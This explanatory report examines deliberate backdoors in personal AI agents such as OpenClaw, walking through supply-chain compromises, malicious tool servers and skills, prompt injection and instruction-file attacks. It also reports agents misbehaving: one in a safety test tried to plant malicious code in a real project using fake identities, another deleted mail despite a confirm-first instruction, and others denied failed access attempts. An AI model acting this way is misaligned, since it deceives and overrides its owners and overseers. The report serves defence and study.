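# Deliberate backdoors in personal AI agents: how they are planted and how they can be found

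## What is a deliberate loophole in an AI agent, and who could put one there?

An AI agent is a language model with tools it can use to act, such as a mail account, a folder of files, a web browser or a command line. A personal agent works for one owner, usually with the owner's own accounts and passwords. A backdoor in such an agent is a hidden function that somebody built in on purpose to serve someone other than the owner. A backdoor disguised as an ordinary programming mistake can also be called a deliberate loophole.

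Backdoors are much older than language models. Computer scientists wrote about "trapdoor" entry points into shared computers as early as 1967, and investigators have since found backdoors in products as different as an encryption standard and a music CD. A backdoor in a personal agent can give an attacker more reach, because the agent may have what security teams call "privileged access", the ability to read or change almost anything. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, applies the term to an assistant that people install on their own computers.

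### OpenClaw and the access it takes

The owner of a small business might install OpenClaw on a home computer and connect it to the work inbox, the documents folder and the command line. OpenClaw is free, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 (early users knew it as Clawdbot, then Moltbot). A non-profit foundation now looks after it. The program runs on the owner's machine and takes instructions through a chat app such as Signal or Telegram. It usually uses an outside company's language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. Its rivals include Dots, Hermes, Muse and Grok Bot, which three Singaporean agencies named alongside OpenClaw in a public warning about personal agents on November 6, 2026, according to UA.News' *Singapore authorities warn of risks of personal AI agents*.

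OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that the assistant can run any shell command, read and write files, reach network services and, once it has a messaging account, message anyone. By default, it runs commands on the host computer without asking first. The developers call this a deliberate choice for a single trusted owner, not a vulnerability in itself. Restricting these powers makes the assistant less useful, since it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life (Krebs on Security, 2026).

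In OpenClaw's *Security*, the same developers describe the defaults as conservative, and they mostly are against strangers. On an ordinary installation, the program accepts connections only from its own machine, and on most chat channels an unknown sender gets a pairing code instead of an answer. These defaults limit access from outside, so they don't keep out a hidden function that arrived with the software.

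### The parts of an agent

An agent is an assembly of parts from different makers, and a backdoor can sit in any of them.

The first component is the model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into more text. It cannot send an email by itself, but it can write a tool call, which is a request for the software around it to carry out an action. If the model is hosted, the agent's owner cannot look inside it. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated OpenClaw and noted that the agent uses its upstream model without any validation of the model's safety alignment or of the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

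Some owners prefer an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. The files that come with the weights also deserve attention. They include a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads, and a chat template, which joins the conversation into one string and marks which words come from the system, the user and the model. The template therefore determines who appears to be speaking. OpenClaw's developers warn in their security guide that some self-hosted model servers accept these marks even when they appear inside a web page or an email, so a stranger's text can pass for a system instruction. OpenClaw therefore strips the known marks of several model families from outside material, but this filter offers no protection if the template itself is malicious.

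The agent program, often called a harness, is ordinary software around the model that passes it messages, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. OpenClaw's central component is the Gateway, which holds the settings, the credentials and the connections to chat services, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. Plugins, which extend the agent program, run inside the Gateway's process. The developers advise owners to treat plugins as trusted code, since nothing prevents a bad one from accessing everything the Gateway holds.

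Plain files control all of this. One configuration file sets which model the agent uses and which tools it may call. A separate folder, the workspace, contains instructions in everyday language. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, one file there holds operating rules and another holds the agent's persona and limits. The agent loads both at the start of every session, so a single sentence added to either would reach the model every time. Under OpenClaw's trust model, anyone who can change the settings folder is a trusted operator, so file permissions are the only check. The agent can also reach files outside the workspace unless sandboxing (running it in a closed-off compartment) is on. The documentation is inconsistent about whether that is the default. The diagram in OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, still marked as a draft, shows a sandbox as the default, while the security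 guide says the owner has to switch sandboxing on, so owners should check their own setup.

A tool server is a separate program that offers the agent actions such as sending mail, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The server also supplies a written description of each action, which the model reads as guidance, so the server can influence the model's choices as well as handle the owner's data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) observes that a malicious server looks the same to the agent as an honest one.

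Skills are installable bundles of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach the agent a task. Owners download them from a public site called a registry; OpenClaw's is ClawHub. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester who publicly experimented with attacks on OpenClaw, compared ClawHub to a mobile app store in an interview for 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. Phones normally isolate each app, however, whereas MITRE found that third-party skills run with the agent's full privileges and can write directly into its lasting memory. OpenClaw's developers list the same gap in their threat model. The risk is greater because a skill in the workspace takes precedence over a built-in one of the same name, and an edit to a skill's instructions can take effect on the agent's next turn.

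OpenClaw's memory consists of daily logs and an optional file of long-term notes. MITRE found that the agent stores all text there in the same way, whether it came from the owner, a web page or a skill, with no trust level or expiry date. Months later, a sentence saved from a web page may read like the owner's own wish.

Updates, finally, can replace the agent program and much else besides. OpenClaw's threat model still has the signing of updates and the pinning of versions on its list of recommendations, at medium-term priority. (A signature would let the owner's computer verify who made an update; pinning holds it to one known version.)

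Chu divides an agent into seven layers and argues that a control which reads only one layer cannot detect an attack whose payload lies wholly in another. The control receives the same input with or without the attack, so the probability of an alarm stays at its baseline. This is close to true by definition, and real attacks seldom stay within one layer. A backdoor in the weights that steals mail, for example, must at some point produce a tool call, which a log can record. Still, the parts should be checked separately, because a clean scan of the skills folder is no evidence about the model.

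### Backdoors, bugs and injected instructions

Every backdoor has a payload, which is what it does, and most have a trigger, the condition that switches it on, such as a phrase, a date or a topic. In the small-business example, a mail skill might work correctly until a message mentions an invoice (the trigger) and then forward a copy to a stranger (the payload). The backdoor in postmark-mcp, a tool server for sending mail, had no trigger and copied outgoing messages to an outsider.

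A trigger lets an attacker delay the harm until long after installing the payload. Chu classifies attacks by the length of this delay and calls planted triggers dormant, because the condition may occur only after thousands of sessions and may never occur during a test. Triggers can be hidden in the model's weights. In an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues that Chu cites, standard safety training failed to remove triggers that the researchers had trained into a model.

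An accidental bug can do the same damage as a deliberate loophole. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages from her inbox en masse. Krebs on Security recounts that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Nothing in the account suggests sabotage, but sabotage would have left the inbox looking the same, so an investigator cannot tell from the damage alone whether it was deliberate.

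Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email. The attacker needs no access to any part of the agent. Chu attributes the weakness to confusion over whose instructions take priority. In principle, an agent should give most weight to its developer, then to its operator, then to the user, and least to text from its environment, but most agents treat that text as though it carried authority. OpenClaw's developers point out that blocking unknown senders does not solve the problem, because the owner will eventually ask the agent to read something a stranger wrote.

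A backdoor is part of the agent, while an injected instruction arrives with the material the agent reads. An injection can easily create a backdoor, though. The security firm HiddenLayer showed that a malicious web page could get OpenClaw to run a script, and that the script could then plant lasting instructions in the agent's future system prompts, through which an attacker could keep sending commands. MITRE's account of the demonstration calls the result an implant, and it fits the definition of a backdoor from the moment it is planted.

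A real attack in early 2026 worked in a similar way. The attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and Cline's automated triage tool read the title. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update. As a result, OpenClaw was installed with full system access on thousands of machines whose owners had not asked for it. Krebs on Security reported the attack, drawing on an analysis by the security firm grith.ai.

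### Why intent is hard to prove

In November 2003, Linux developers discovered a two-line change to the kernel, the core of the operating system, that none of them had approved. The change appeared to check whether a program was running with administrator rights, but it actually granted those rights because it used an operator that assigns a value instead of one that compares two values. Programmers also make this mistake by accident, so a reviewer who noticed it might well have corrected it and moved on. An accident was hard to believe in this case because someone had inserted the change by tampering with the system that records who changed what.

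The case shows that evidence of intent tends to come from how the faulty code got there, how hard someone tried to hide it, and whether it helps one particular party under one particular condition. The code alone rarely proves intent. A flaw that anyone can exploit at any time is more likely to be a mistake, although a patient attacker who knows this can deliberately plant one like that.

A deliberate loophole is harder to define in an AI agent than in other software, because much of what would look sinister elsewhere, such as running commands without asking, is a documented feature of agents. If the maker had not disclosed it, the same behaviour would look much like a backdoor, so the definition depends partly on disclosure. OpenClaw's developers normally close reports that show only prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, a login or a sandbox. That rule is reasonable, since nobody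 has solved prompt injection and the reports would never end. But if a contributor quietly made the agent a little easier to inject, the change would resemble a known limitation.

It is harder to tell whether a loophole is deliberate in a model than in ordinary software, because there is no line of code to examine. Suppose the business owner's agent keeps recommending one accounting package. Somebody may have planted examples in the training data to favor it, or the data may simply include a lot of that company's advertising from the web. Reading the model's weights, which are just numbers, would not show which happened.

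The owner can often act before knowing the author's motive. If a function sends mail to a stranger, the owner has to remove it, whatever its author intended. Motive matters afterwards, when the owner decides whether to keep the author's other add-ons and whether to look for a second backdoor.

### Who could plant one

Chu's survey places the most trust in an agent's developer and none in outside suppliers of components, and it warns that a defence is unsound if it assumes everyone is honest. An owner deciding whom to worry about needs to distinguish between these suppliers, because a volunteer who maintains a library and a stranger who uploads a skill have very different reach.

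| Who | Parts within reach | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the agent or the model | Model and training, agent program, default settings, updates; in a hosted service also servers the owner never sees | The owner's data; advice that favours its own products or a paying partner; access for a government that demands it |
| Employee of a vendor | Whatever the job touches, such as training data, source code or the release process | Money from a buyer of data; remote access that outlasts the job; influence over what the model tells many people |
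| Volunteer maintainer | Agent program or a library it depends on, and their updates | Remote control of many computers at once; credentials |
| Thief of a maintainer's account | The same parts as the maintainer, until someone notices | Passwords and wallet keys to sell quickly; remote control |
| Author of an add-on (skill, tool server or plugin) | The add-on and whatever the agent lets it touch; often memory too | Mail and files; card numbers; posts in the owner's name |
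| Publisher or repackager of a model | Weights, tokenizer, chat template | Influence over advice; tool calls that leak data when a trigger appears |

Attackers in the upper rows have the widest reach, but those in the lower rows can get in most easily. Anyone can upload a skill, and MITRE rates supply-chain attacks through third-party skills as "realized", its label for techniques already used in real attacks. According to *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious instructions in OpenClaw's skills registry, attackers could steal credit card numbers and credentials for LinkedIn and cryptocurrency wallets, and manipulate social media on a large scale.

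Someone who takes over an established developer's account inherits its download counts and reputation, as O'Reilly told 404 Media. Checks on new publishers don't catch this. ClawHub requires a GitHub account at least 14 days old, which slows down someone with a throwaway account but doesn't stop someone who has stolen an older one. An attacker can also build a good reputation on purpose, as the person behind the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 did by first spending about two years as a helpful volunteer.

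Vendors and their staff are the hardest to reason about, because the owner has to trust them for the agent to work at all. A vendor may add a backdoor out of greed or because the law requires one, and someone else may end up using it. For example, the US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required telecommunications companies to build in a means of wiretapping, and in 2024 the US government found that Chinese hackers had been listening in through it.

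### What changes when the target is an agent

A backdoor in an agent starts with whatever access the owner has already given the agent, whereas a malicious program on an ordinary computer often has to steal a password or trick the user into granting a permission. In OpenClaw, that access can include other agents' conversations, since by default any agent with tools and no sandbox can read the sessions of every other agent on the same Gateway. The agent also has a tool for scheduling jobs, which a backdoor could use to keep acting after the chat has ended.

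The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. His rule of thumb is that an agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft. The rule concerns prompt injection, in which the attacker's instruction reaches the agent through untrusted content. With a backdoor, the instruction is already in the agent, so private data and a way to send it out are enough. Keeping the agent away from strange web pages therefore blocks injection but doesn't prevent theft through a backdoor.

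The theft is also hard to spot while it is happening, because a mail assistant routinely sends messages from the owner's account to outside addresses. O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet. He described how an intruder with access to one could take data out through the agent's existing connections, so that it resembles normal traffic, and filter or rewrite messages before the owner sees them. His intruder came in through a misconfigured panel, but a backdoor in the agent program would give an attacker the same access.

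That second ability undermines the owner's usual check, which is to ask the agent what it did. Few people read a log of tool calls when they can read a summary. Summaries can also be wrong without a backdoor. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, the company NewCore reported that two Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts, all unsuccessful, and that the bot denied what it had done. This report is secondhand, and NewCore sells security for AI agents, so the claim deserves some caution. If it is right, an agent's own account of its actions is poor evidence even when nobody has tampered with the agent.

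The Singaporean agencies advised people to keep agents away from banking, government and medical accounts. They added that owners may be liable for what their agents do, depending on the circumstances and the law.

### Measuring whether a check works

Research on backdoors mostly reports results as three percentages. The detection rate is the share of malicious items that a check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The attack success rate, which measures the backdoor rather than the check, is the share of cases with the trigger present in which the payload runs.

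A scanner's detection rate alone is not enough to tell whether the scanner is usable. Suppose a registry holds 1,000 skills, 20 of them malicious, and a scanner flags 18 of the malicious ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its detection rate is 90% (18/20) and its false-positive rate is 5% (49/980), but 49 of the 67 flagged skills are harmless, so nearly three out of four flags are wrong. If only one of the 1,000 skills were malicious, the same scanner would raise about 50 false alarms and at most one true one.

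Two malicious skills got past the scanner. A researcher who knows the trigger for one of them presents that trigger 50 times, and the payload runs 40 times, an attack success rate of 80%. The business owner, who does not know the trigger, tests the same skill on a week of ordinary mail that never contains the trigger and sees nothing wrong.

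## How can the agent program, its settings or its updates be tampered with?

An agent program is ordinary software, so someone can build a backdoor into it as they would into any other program. The best-documented case is XZ Utils, a free set of file-compression tools that comes with most Linux systems. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered that two of its releases contained a backdoor that gave an unknown person a way into the computers that ran them.

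### The XZ Utils backdoor

The person behind it used the name Jia Tan and started working on the project in 2021. Lasse Collin, the lead maintainer, was an unpaid volunteer. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same person or group, pressured Collin, who eventually gave Jia Tan a maintainer's permissions. In February 2024 Jia Tan put the backdoor into version 5.6.0. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Some commentators suspect a government, mostly because the attacker was patient and careful, but that is fairly weak evidence.

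Open-source projects often publish their code in two places. The repository shows every change and who made it, while the release package is an archive that Linux distributors download and build. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that one part of the XZ backdoor existed only in the release packages. Most of it was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files, although no test in version 5.6.0 used them. During the build, a script from the release package unpacked the hidden code and inserted it into the program. Anyone who built XZ from the repository got a working program without the backdoor, and a reviewer reading the repository saw, at most, some data files with no obvious purpose.

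The script also did nothing unless a Linux distributor appeared to be building its own package. Freund thought the likely aim was to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

The backdoor targeted the server program for SSH, the standard way of logging in to another computer over a network. SSH doesn't use XZ directly, but several Linux distributions had modified it so that it loaded XZ's code. The backdoor let anyone with a particular private key, a secret number that the attacker kept, run commands on the machine. Logins worked as usual for everyone else, so a tester without the key could have tried any number of passwords without triggering the backdoor. The key is also good evidence of intent, because an accidental bug wouldn't require one.

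Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor by accident. He had noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time on a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting faults. A login attempt that normally failed after 0.3 seconds took 0.8 seconds. The backdoor caused most of that delay by searching the computer's memory for the functions it was designed to replace.

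Jia Tan had already tried to remove the memory errors in version 5.6.1 and had discussed these "fixes" on mailing lists. Freund thought those messages made it less likely that someone had simply taken over Jia Tan's computer. The damage was small because most of the distributions that had adopted the two versions had put them only in pre-release systems. If the backdoor's search had been faster, Freund would have had less reason to investigate. In August 2025, the security company Binarly found at least 35 system images on a public download site that still contained the backdoor.

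The contributor can also be an AI agent. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI models could break into simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It kept this up for 34 hours and hid the code behind a working bug fix, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Its method was close to Jia Tan's, but Jia Tan took more than two years. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access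 and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it is unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

### Between the source code and the owner's computer

Updates to an agent reach users by much the same route as a release of XZ. Developers change the code in a repository, an automated build system turns it into a package, and a registry or marketplace delivers the package to users. In four cases since July 2025, attackers have used this route to get malicious or unauthorised versions of software to users. The software in these cases is for programmers, but Amazon Q Developer, Cline and Claude Code resemble personal agents in that they can edit files and run commands. LiteLLM is a library that other programs, including agents, use to call models from many companies.

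The dates and versions in the table come from the makers' and distributors' accounts: AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026) for Cline, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and Cursor's *Security notice — malicious version of Anthropic.claude-code (2.1.313)*. Cursor later added version 2.1.312 to its notice. The security company StepSecurity estimated the number of Cline downloads, and Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* repeats that estimate.

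| Software | Affected versions | When users could get them | Known exposure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer extension | 1.84.0 | July 2025; AWS gives no hours | AWS gives no number | Version 1.85.0 |
| Cline command-line program | 2.3.0 | February 17, 2026, for about 8 hours | Roughly 4,000 downloads | Version 2.4.0 |
| LiteLLM | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 24, 2026, for about 40 minutes by LiteLLM's account | LiteLLM gives no number | Version 1.83.0 |
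| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 | October 29, 2026, for about 11 hours | At most 5,000 users | Cursor removed both and rebuilt the marketplace |

In the Amazon case, the malicious code was in the public repository, where anyone could have read it. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, had left a GitHub token (in effect, a password for programs) in its build configuration, and the token gave more access than the build needed. An intruder used the token to add code, and the next release included that code automatically. The first malicious change seems to date from July 13, ten days before AWS published its bulletin, according to researcher Michael Bargury's reconstruction, reported by CyberInsider.

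JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes a function that started Amazon's own agent with a prompt telling it to produce commands for wiping the computer and the user's cloud resources. A scanner that looks for known malicious programs could easily miss this, because the destructive work was left to a legitimate agent that the user had installed on purpose. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running. The attacker claimed the aim was to expose "AI security theater". The failure fits that explanation, but an attacker who had made a mistake would also have good reason to offer it.

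Cline's case began with the automated triage tool described earlier, which read bug reports from strangers and could run commands. Rizwan explains that the tool had few permissions but shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the nightly release job. An attacker who planted files in the cache could run code inside the release job, which had access to the publishing credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness privately on January 1, 2026. Cline did not act until Khan made it public on February 9, then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line program. The management page showed no active tokens, so the staff believed they had finished. On February 17, an outsider used the token that still worked to publish version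 2.3.0.

That version differed from the previous one in its version number and a single added instruction, which installed OpenClaw. The main program file was byte-for-byte identical. Rizwan argues that the harm was low because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. That is mostly right for this payload, since OpenClaw does little until somebody sets it up, but the attacker could have used the same instruction to install anything. Download counts overstate the number of people affected, because automated systems download packages too. Microsoft's threat researchers saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

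The attackers in the LiteLLM case probably got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for known weaknesses. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's build system did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it fetched and ran a malicious copy after attackers tampered with Trivy. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held LiteLLM's long-lived publishing passwords. The attackers apparently took those passwords and uploaded their own packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python software, without going through the build system.

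The two malicious LiteLLM versions searched computers for passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials and sent what they found to an outside server. This theft would be serious for any agent that used the library, because agents use such credentials to act for their owners. LiteLLM warned that users could also have installed the versions indirectly, through agent frameworks or MCP servers that depend on the library.

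A mistake by the attackers exposed the theft. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that the second version started copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers found the cause at 11:48 UTC. In response, the attackers flooded the public bug report with automated comments and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned". Sources disagree on when PyPI blocked the packages. LiteLLM says it was about 40 minutes after the first upload at 10:39, while Integrity360 says it was at 13:38, nearly three hours after the upload. The later time fits better with the discovery at FutureSearch, though LiteLLM was in direct contact with PyPI. Whichever is right, it is safer for owners to use the longer window in LiteLLM's advice, which runs until 16:00.

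Afterwards, Cline and LiteLLM compared their published packages with the source code in their repositories. Cline checked every release since December 21, 2025, the day it introduced the vulnerable triage tool, and LiteLLM checked releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. Neither found further tampering. This comparison is a strong check for malicious packages published with a stolen password, and it would also have revealed the extra script in XZ's release packages. It would have missed the Amazon prompt, because that was in the source as well as the package.

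An owner who installs a vendor's agent from another company's marketplace has to trust both companies, because the marketplace can deliver a version that the vendor never made. Cursor, a code editor with its own AI agent, runs a marketplace for other companies' extensions, including Anthropic's Claude Code. On October 29, 2026, the marketplace offered two modified versions of the Claude Code extension. According to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), Microsoft analysed the malicious code and reported that Anthropic said nobody had breached its systems. Microsoft found no malicious copies in its own marketplace or on npm.

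The security firm Phorion found the modified extension. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (2026), by Phorion's chief executive, Hall, reports that the extension was normal except for extra code at the front, which ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in over SSH, tried to connect to the attacker's server and set itself to run again whenever the computer started. It also collected the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access keys. In Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), Hall says the attacker could use these names to decide which machines to go after first.

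Remote access failed on most machines because the code contained errors and lacked the administrator rights to turn on SSH. Hall warned that the backdoor would start working if a user later turned on remote login. Uninstalling the extension could also leave its startup files running. Cursor told users to look for a key labelled "svc-telemetry", a name that could pass for routine usage reporting. Hall recommends checking the key's fingerprint as well, because an attacker can easily change the label.

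Cursor temporarily shut down the whole marketplace, changed its access keys and advised affected users to use a different device to replace every password on their machines. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that Cursor found the incident did not affect any other extension.

Most of these versions were short-lived, so waiting a few days before installing an update could be a simple defence. LiteLLM now does this for the software it depends on. A week's delay would have protected owners from the bad Cline, LiteLLM and Claude Code versions. It would have been less reliable against the Amazon prompt and useless against the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for about a month. Waiting also leaves known security holes open for longer, so an urgent security fix may justify an exception. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made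 installation) avoided the malicious versions because the image pinned its components to fixed versions.

### Files that give an agent its orders

An attacker who can't change the agent program may be able to change a file it reads at the start of a session, such as OpenClaw's operating rules. Coding agents often read similar files from the project they are working on, so someone who downloads a project may also download an attacker's instructions to the agent.

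Some of these files contain instructions in ordinary language for the model, which may refuse a suspicious one. Others contain commands that the agent program or editor runs by itself, so the model has no opportunity to refuse them. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes how the Miasma worm, a malicious program that spreads by copying itself, used such commands. It set seven kinds of configuration file to run the same installer, covering Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, the editor VS Code and three package managers. Depending on the tool, opening a project folder or installing the project's components could be enough to start the installer. SafeDep sells protection against such attacks, but readers can check independently that many of these tools run commands automatically, because it is a documented feature.

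Programs often ask users whether they trust a folder before running anything from it. In June 2026, AWS disclosed that versions before 1.65.0 of the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins could automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration files if the user had agreed to trust the project (*CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, 2026). This condition is a fairly weak safeguard, because people who open a project to work on it will usually agree. The flaw looks accidental, but an attacker could exploit it deliberately with a prepared project, and the agent program would not look altered.

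Malicious instructions can also be placed outside a project. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), by the anoni.net community, recounts a case that the company Forever Security described in October 2026. An instruction file in a Downloads folder was written to get Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a malicious package. If the agent loads the file as standing instructions each time it works in that folder, the file acts much more like a backdoor. Otherwise, this is prompt injection.

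Most of these files are short and in plain text, so an owner can read them, which isn't true of a model's weights. But the owner may not notice when they change, because an agent that can write files can usually rewrite its own instructions, as one did in HiddenLayer's demonstration. Keeping a dated copy where the agent cannot write would let the owner compare the two and see which sentences are new.

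### When the vendor is the suspect

In the cases so far, the vendor has been a victim or at worst careless. Some of the checks above fail if the vendor wants to hide a function. Outsiders can compare a package with its source code only if the vendor publishes the source, and the comparison will miss a backdoor that is in both, as it would have missed the Amazon prompt.

A vendor may be able to change what an agent does without releasing a new version, because many programs fetch settings from the vendor's server that can turn features on or off. Suppose a mail agent has a debugging function, off by default, that copies messages to the vendor. The vendor could switch it on for one customer and leave it off for the auditor, and the files on both computers would be identical. A vendor could also use a silent update to send an altered version of the program to a single computer, then replace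 it the next day.

Remote settings and automatic updates also have legitimate uses. A vendor that finds a dangerous fault will want to disable the affected feature everywhere within minutes, and owners who have to approve every update often fall behind on security fixes. The presence of these mechanisms alone is therefore poor evidence of bad intent. It matters more whether the vendor discloses what it can change remotely, whether the owner can refuse changes, and whether the program keeps a record of them.

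Hidden data collection is hard to rule out in a hosted agent because the owner's messages already go to the vendor's servers, and nothing on the owner's computer would show that someone there had kept an extra copy. The owner of a self-hosted agent can record which servers it contacts and look for any that the documentation doesn't explain. But a server's name may be misleading. The LiteLLM thieves sent the stolen data to models.litellm.cloud, which looks official but did not belong to the company.

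The evidence in the four update cases above points to outsiders rather than to vendors acting against their own users. But much of it comes from the companies themselves, and an employee who misuses a publishing token can leave the same record as a thief who stole it. The Cursor case is better supported than most because Phorion and Microsoft independently examined the malicious code.

A vendor's first account of an incident also deserves some caution. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* criticised Amazon's handling of the Q Developer case. In its original bulletin, AWS wrote only that someone had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification", and that the issue had not affected any end users. In a revised bulletin dated two days later, AWS acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension and told customers to remove version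 1.84.0. A customer who had read only the first bulletin could reasonably have concluded that the code was never released, and kept the extension installed. The delay doesn't show that Amazon meant to harm anyone.

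## What have malicious tools and skills done to people's agents?

Almost anyone can upload tools and skills to a registry, so an owner who trusts the agent's vendor still has to think about who wrote the ones the agent uses.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark sends email for other businesses. It had written a tool server, postmark-mcp, that lets an agent send messages through its service. The code was only on GitHub until September 2025, when a developer with no connection to the company copied it and uploaded it to npm under the same name. Postmark later said it had not published the server there before. The copy still named the Postmark employee who wrote the original, so an owner who looked up the author would have found someone who really works there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* says the uploader was a different person.

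The security company Koi found a one-line backdoor in version 1.0.16 of the copy. The line added the developer's own address to outgoing messages' blind-copy field, which recipients can't see. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compared version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18 and found no other notable difference.

The agent couldn't see the extra address either. The server added it after receiving the agent's request to send a message to one person, then returned a confirmation that listed only the intended recipient. A log of the agent's tool calls would have looked normal, so the backdoor was visible only in the server's code and in the record of sent mail. Koi advised users to search their mail logs for giftshop.club, the domain that received the copies.

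The server offered two ways of sending email, and in the code that Snyk published, only one had the added line that copied messages. Emails built from a stored template, which businesses often use for receipts and password resets, were not copied. Koi therefore slightly overstated the backdoor's reach when it wrote that every email was copied.

Koi estimated the damage from roughly 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that 20% of these were in active use, which gives 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000. Koi admitted that it was guessing, and only the downloads were measured. The Hacker News (2025) put the package's total at 1,643 downloads, so the "weekly" figure is close to the lifetime total. As in the Cline case, some downloads probably came from automated systems, and others may have been repeats by the same users, so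 the real number of organisations could be well below 300.

Accounts also differ on how long the package was harmless. Koi stressed that 15 clean versions came first and warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Snyk dates the first version to September 15 and version 1.0.18 to September 17. The registry record supports Snyk. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp v1.0.9*, a copy of the record from September 29, lists that version as 14 days old, and its *postmark-mcp v1.0.18* lists the later version as 12 days old. There may well have been 15 clean versions, but the developer released them all within about two days. Hardly anyone had time to depend on them, and an owner who waited two weeks before installing any new package would have avoided this one.

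The short timeline also weakens Koi's picture of a developer who patiently earned people's trust and then betrayed it. Malice is still a better explanation than carelessness for the line that copied the developer in on messages, because the developer used another company's name, left the line in later releases, and deleted the package without explanation after Koi got in touch. The line could have been a forgotten test, since someone testing a mail tool might well copy themselves in, and so many releases in two days look like the work of a person still getting the package to run. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, classifies the package as malicious from version 1.0.16.

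### The ClawHub campaign

A much bigger attack hit OpenClaw's skills registry a few months later. According to OpenSourceMalware, attackers published 28 malicious skills between January 27 and 29, 2026, and another 386 between January 31 and February 2. All 414 used the same control server.

In the best-known count, Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 (12%) malicious. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search and narrates the report, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked the agent's findings.

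Other companies reported different counts. The blockchain security company SlowMist counted 472 malicious skills. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, traced more than 300 to one account, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. The Chinese security company Antiy found 1,184 malicious packages in the registry's history up to February 5, according to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*. By February 16, Koi had found 824 among more than 10,700 skills.

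The counts differ mostly because the companies counted different things at different times. Koi looked at the skills on the site at the time, while Antiy CERT included packages that ClawHub had already removed. Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell to about 8% because the registry was growing so quickly. There seem to have been few attackers, since Antiy CERT attributes its 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, two of which published 1,067 of them.

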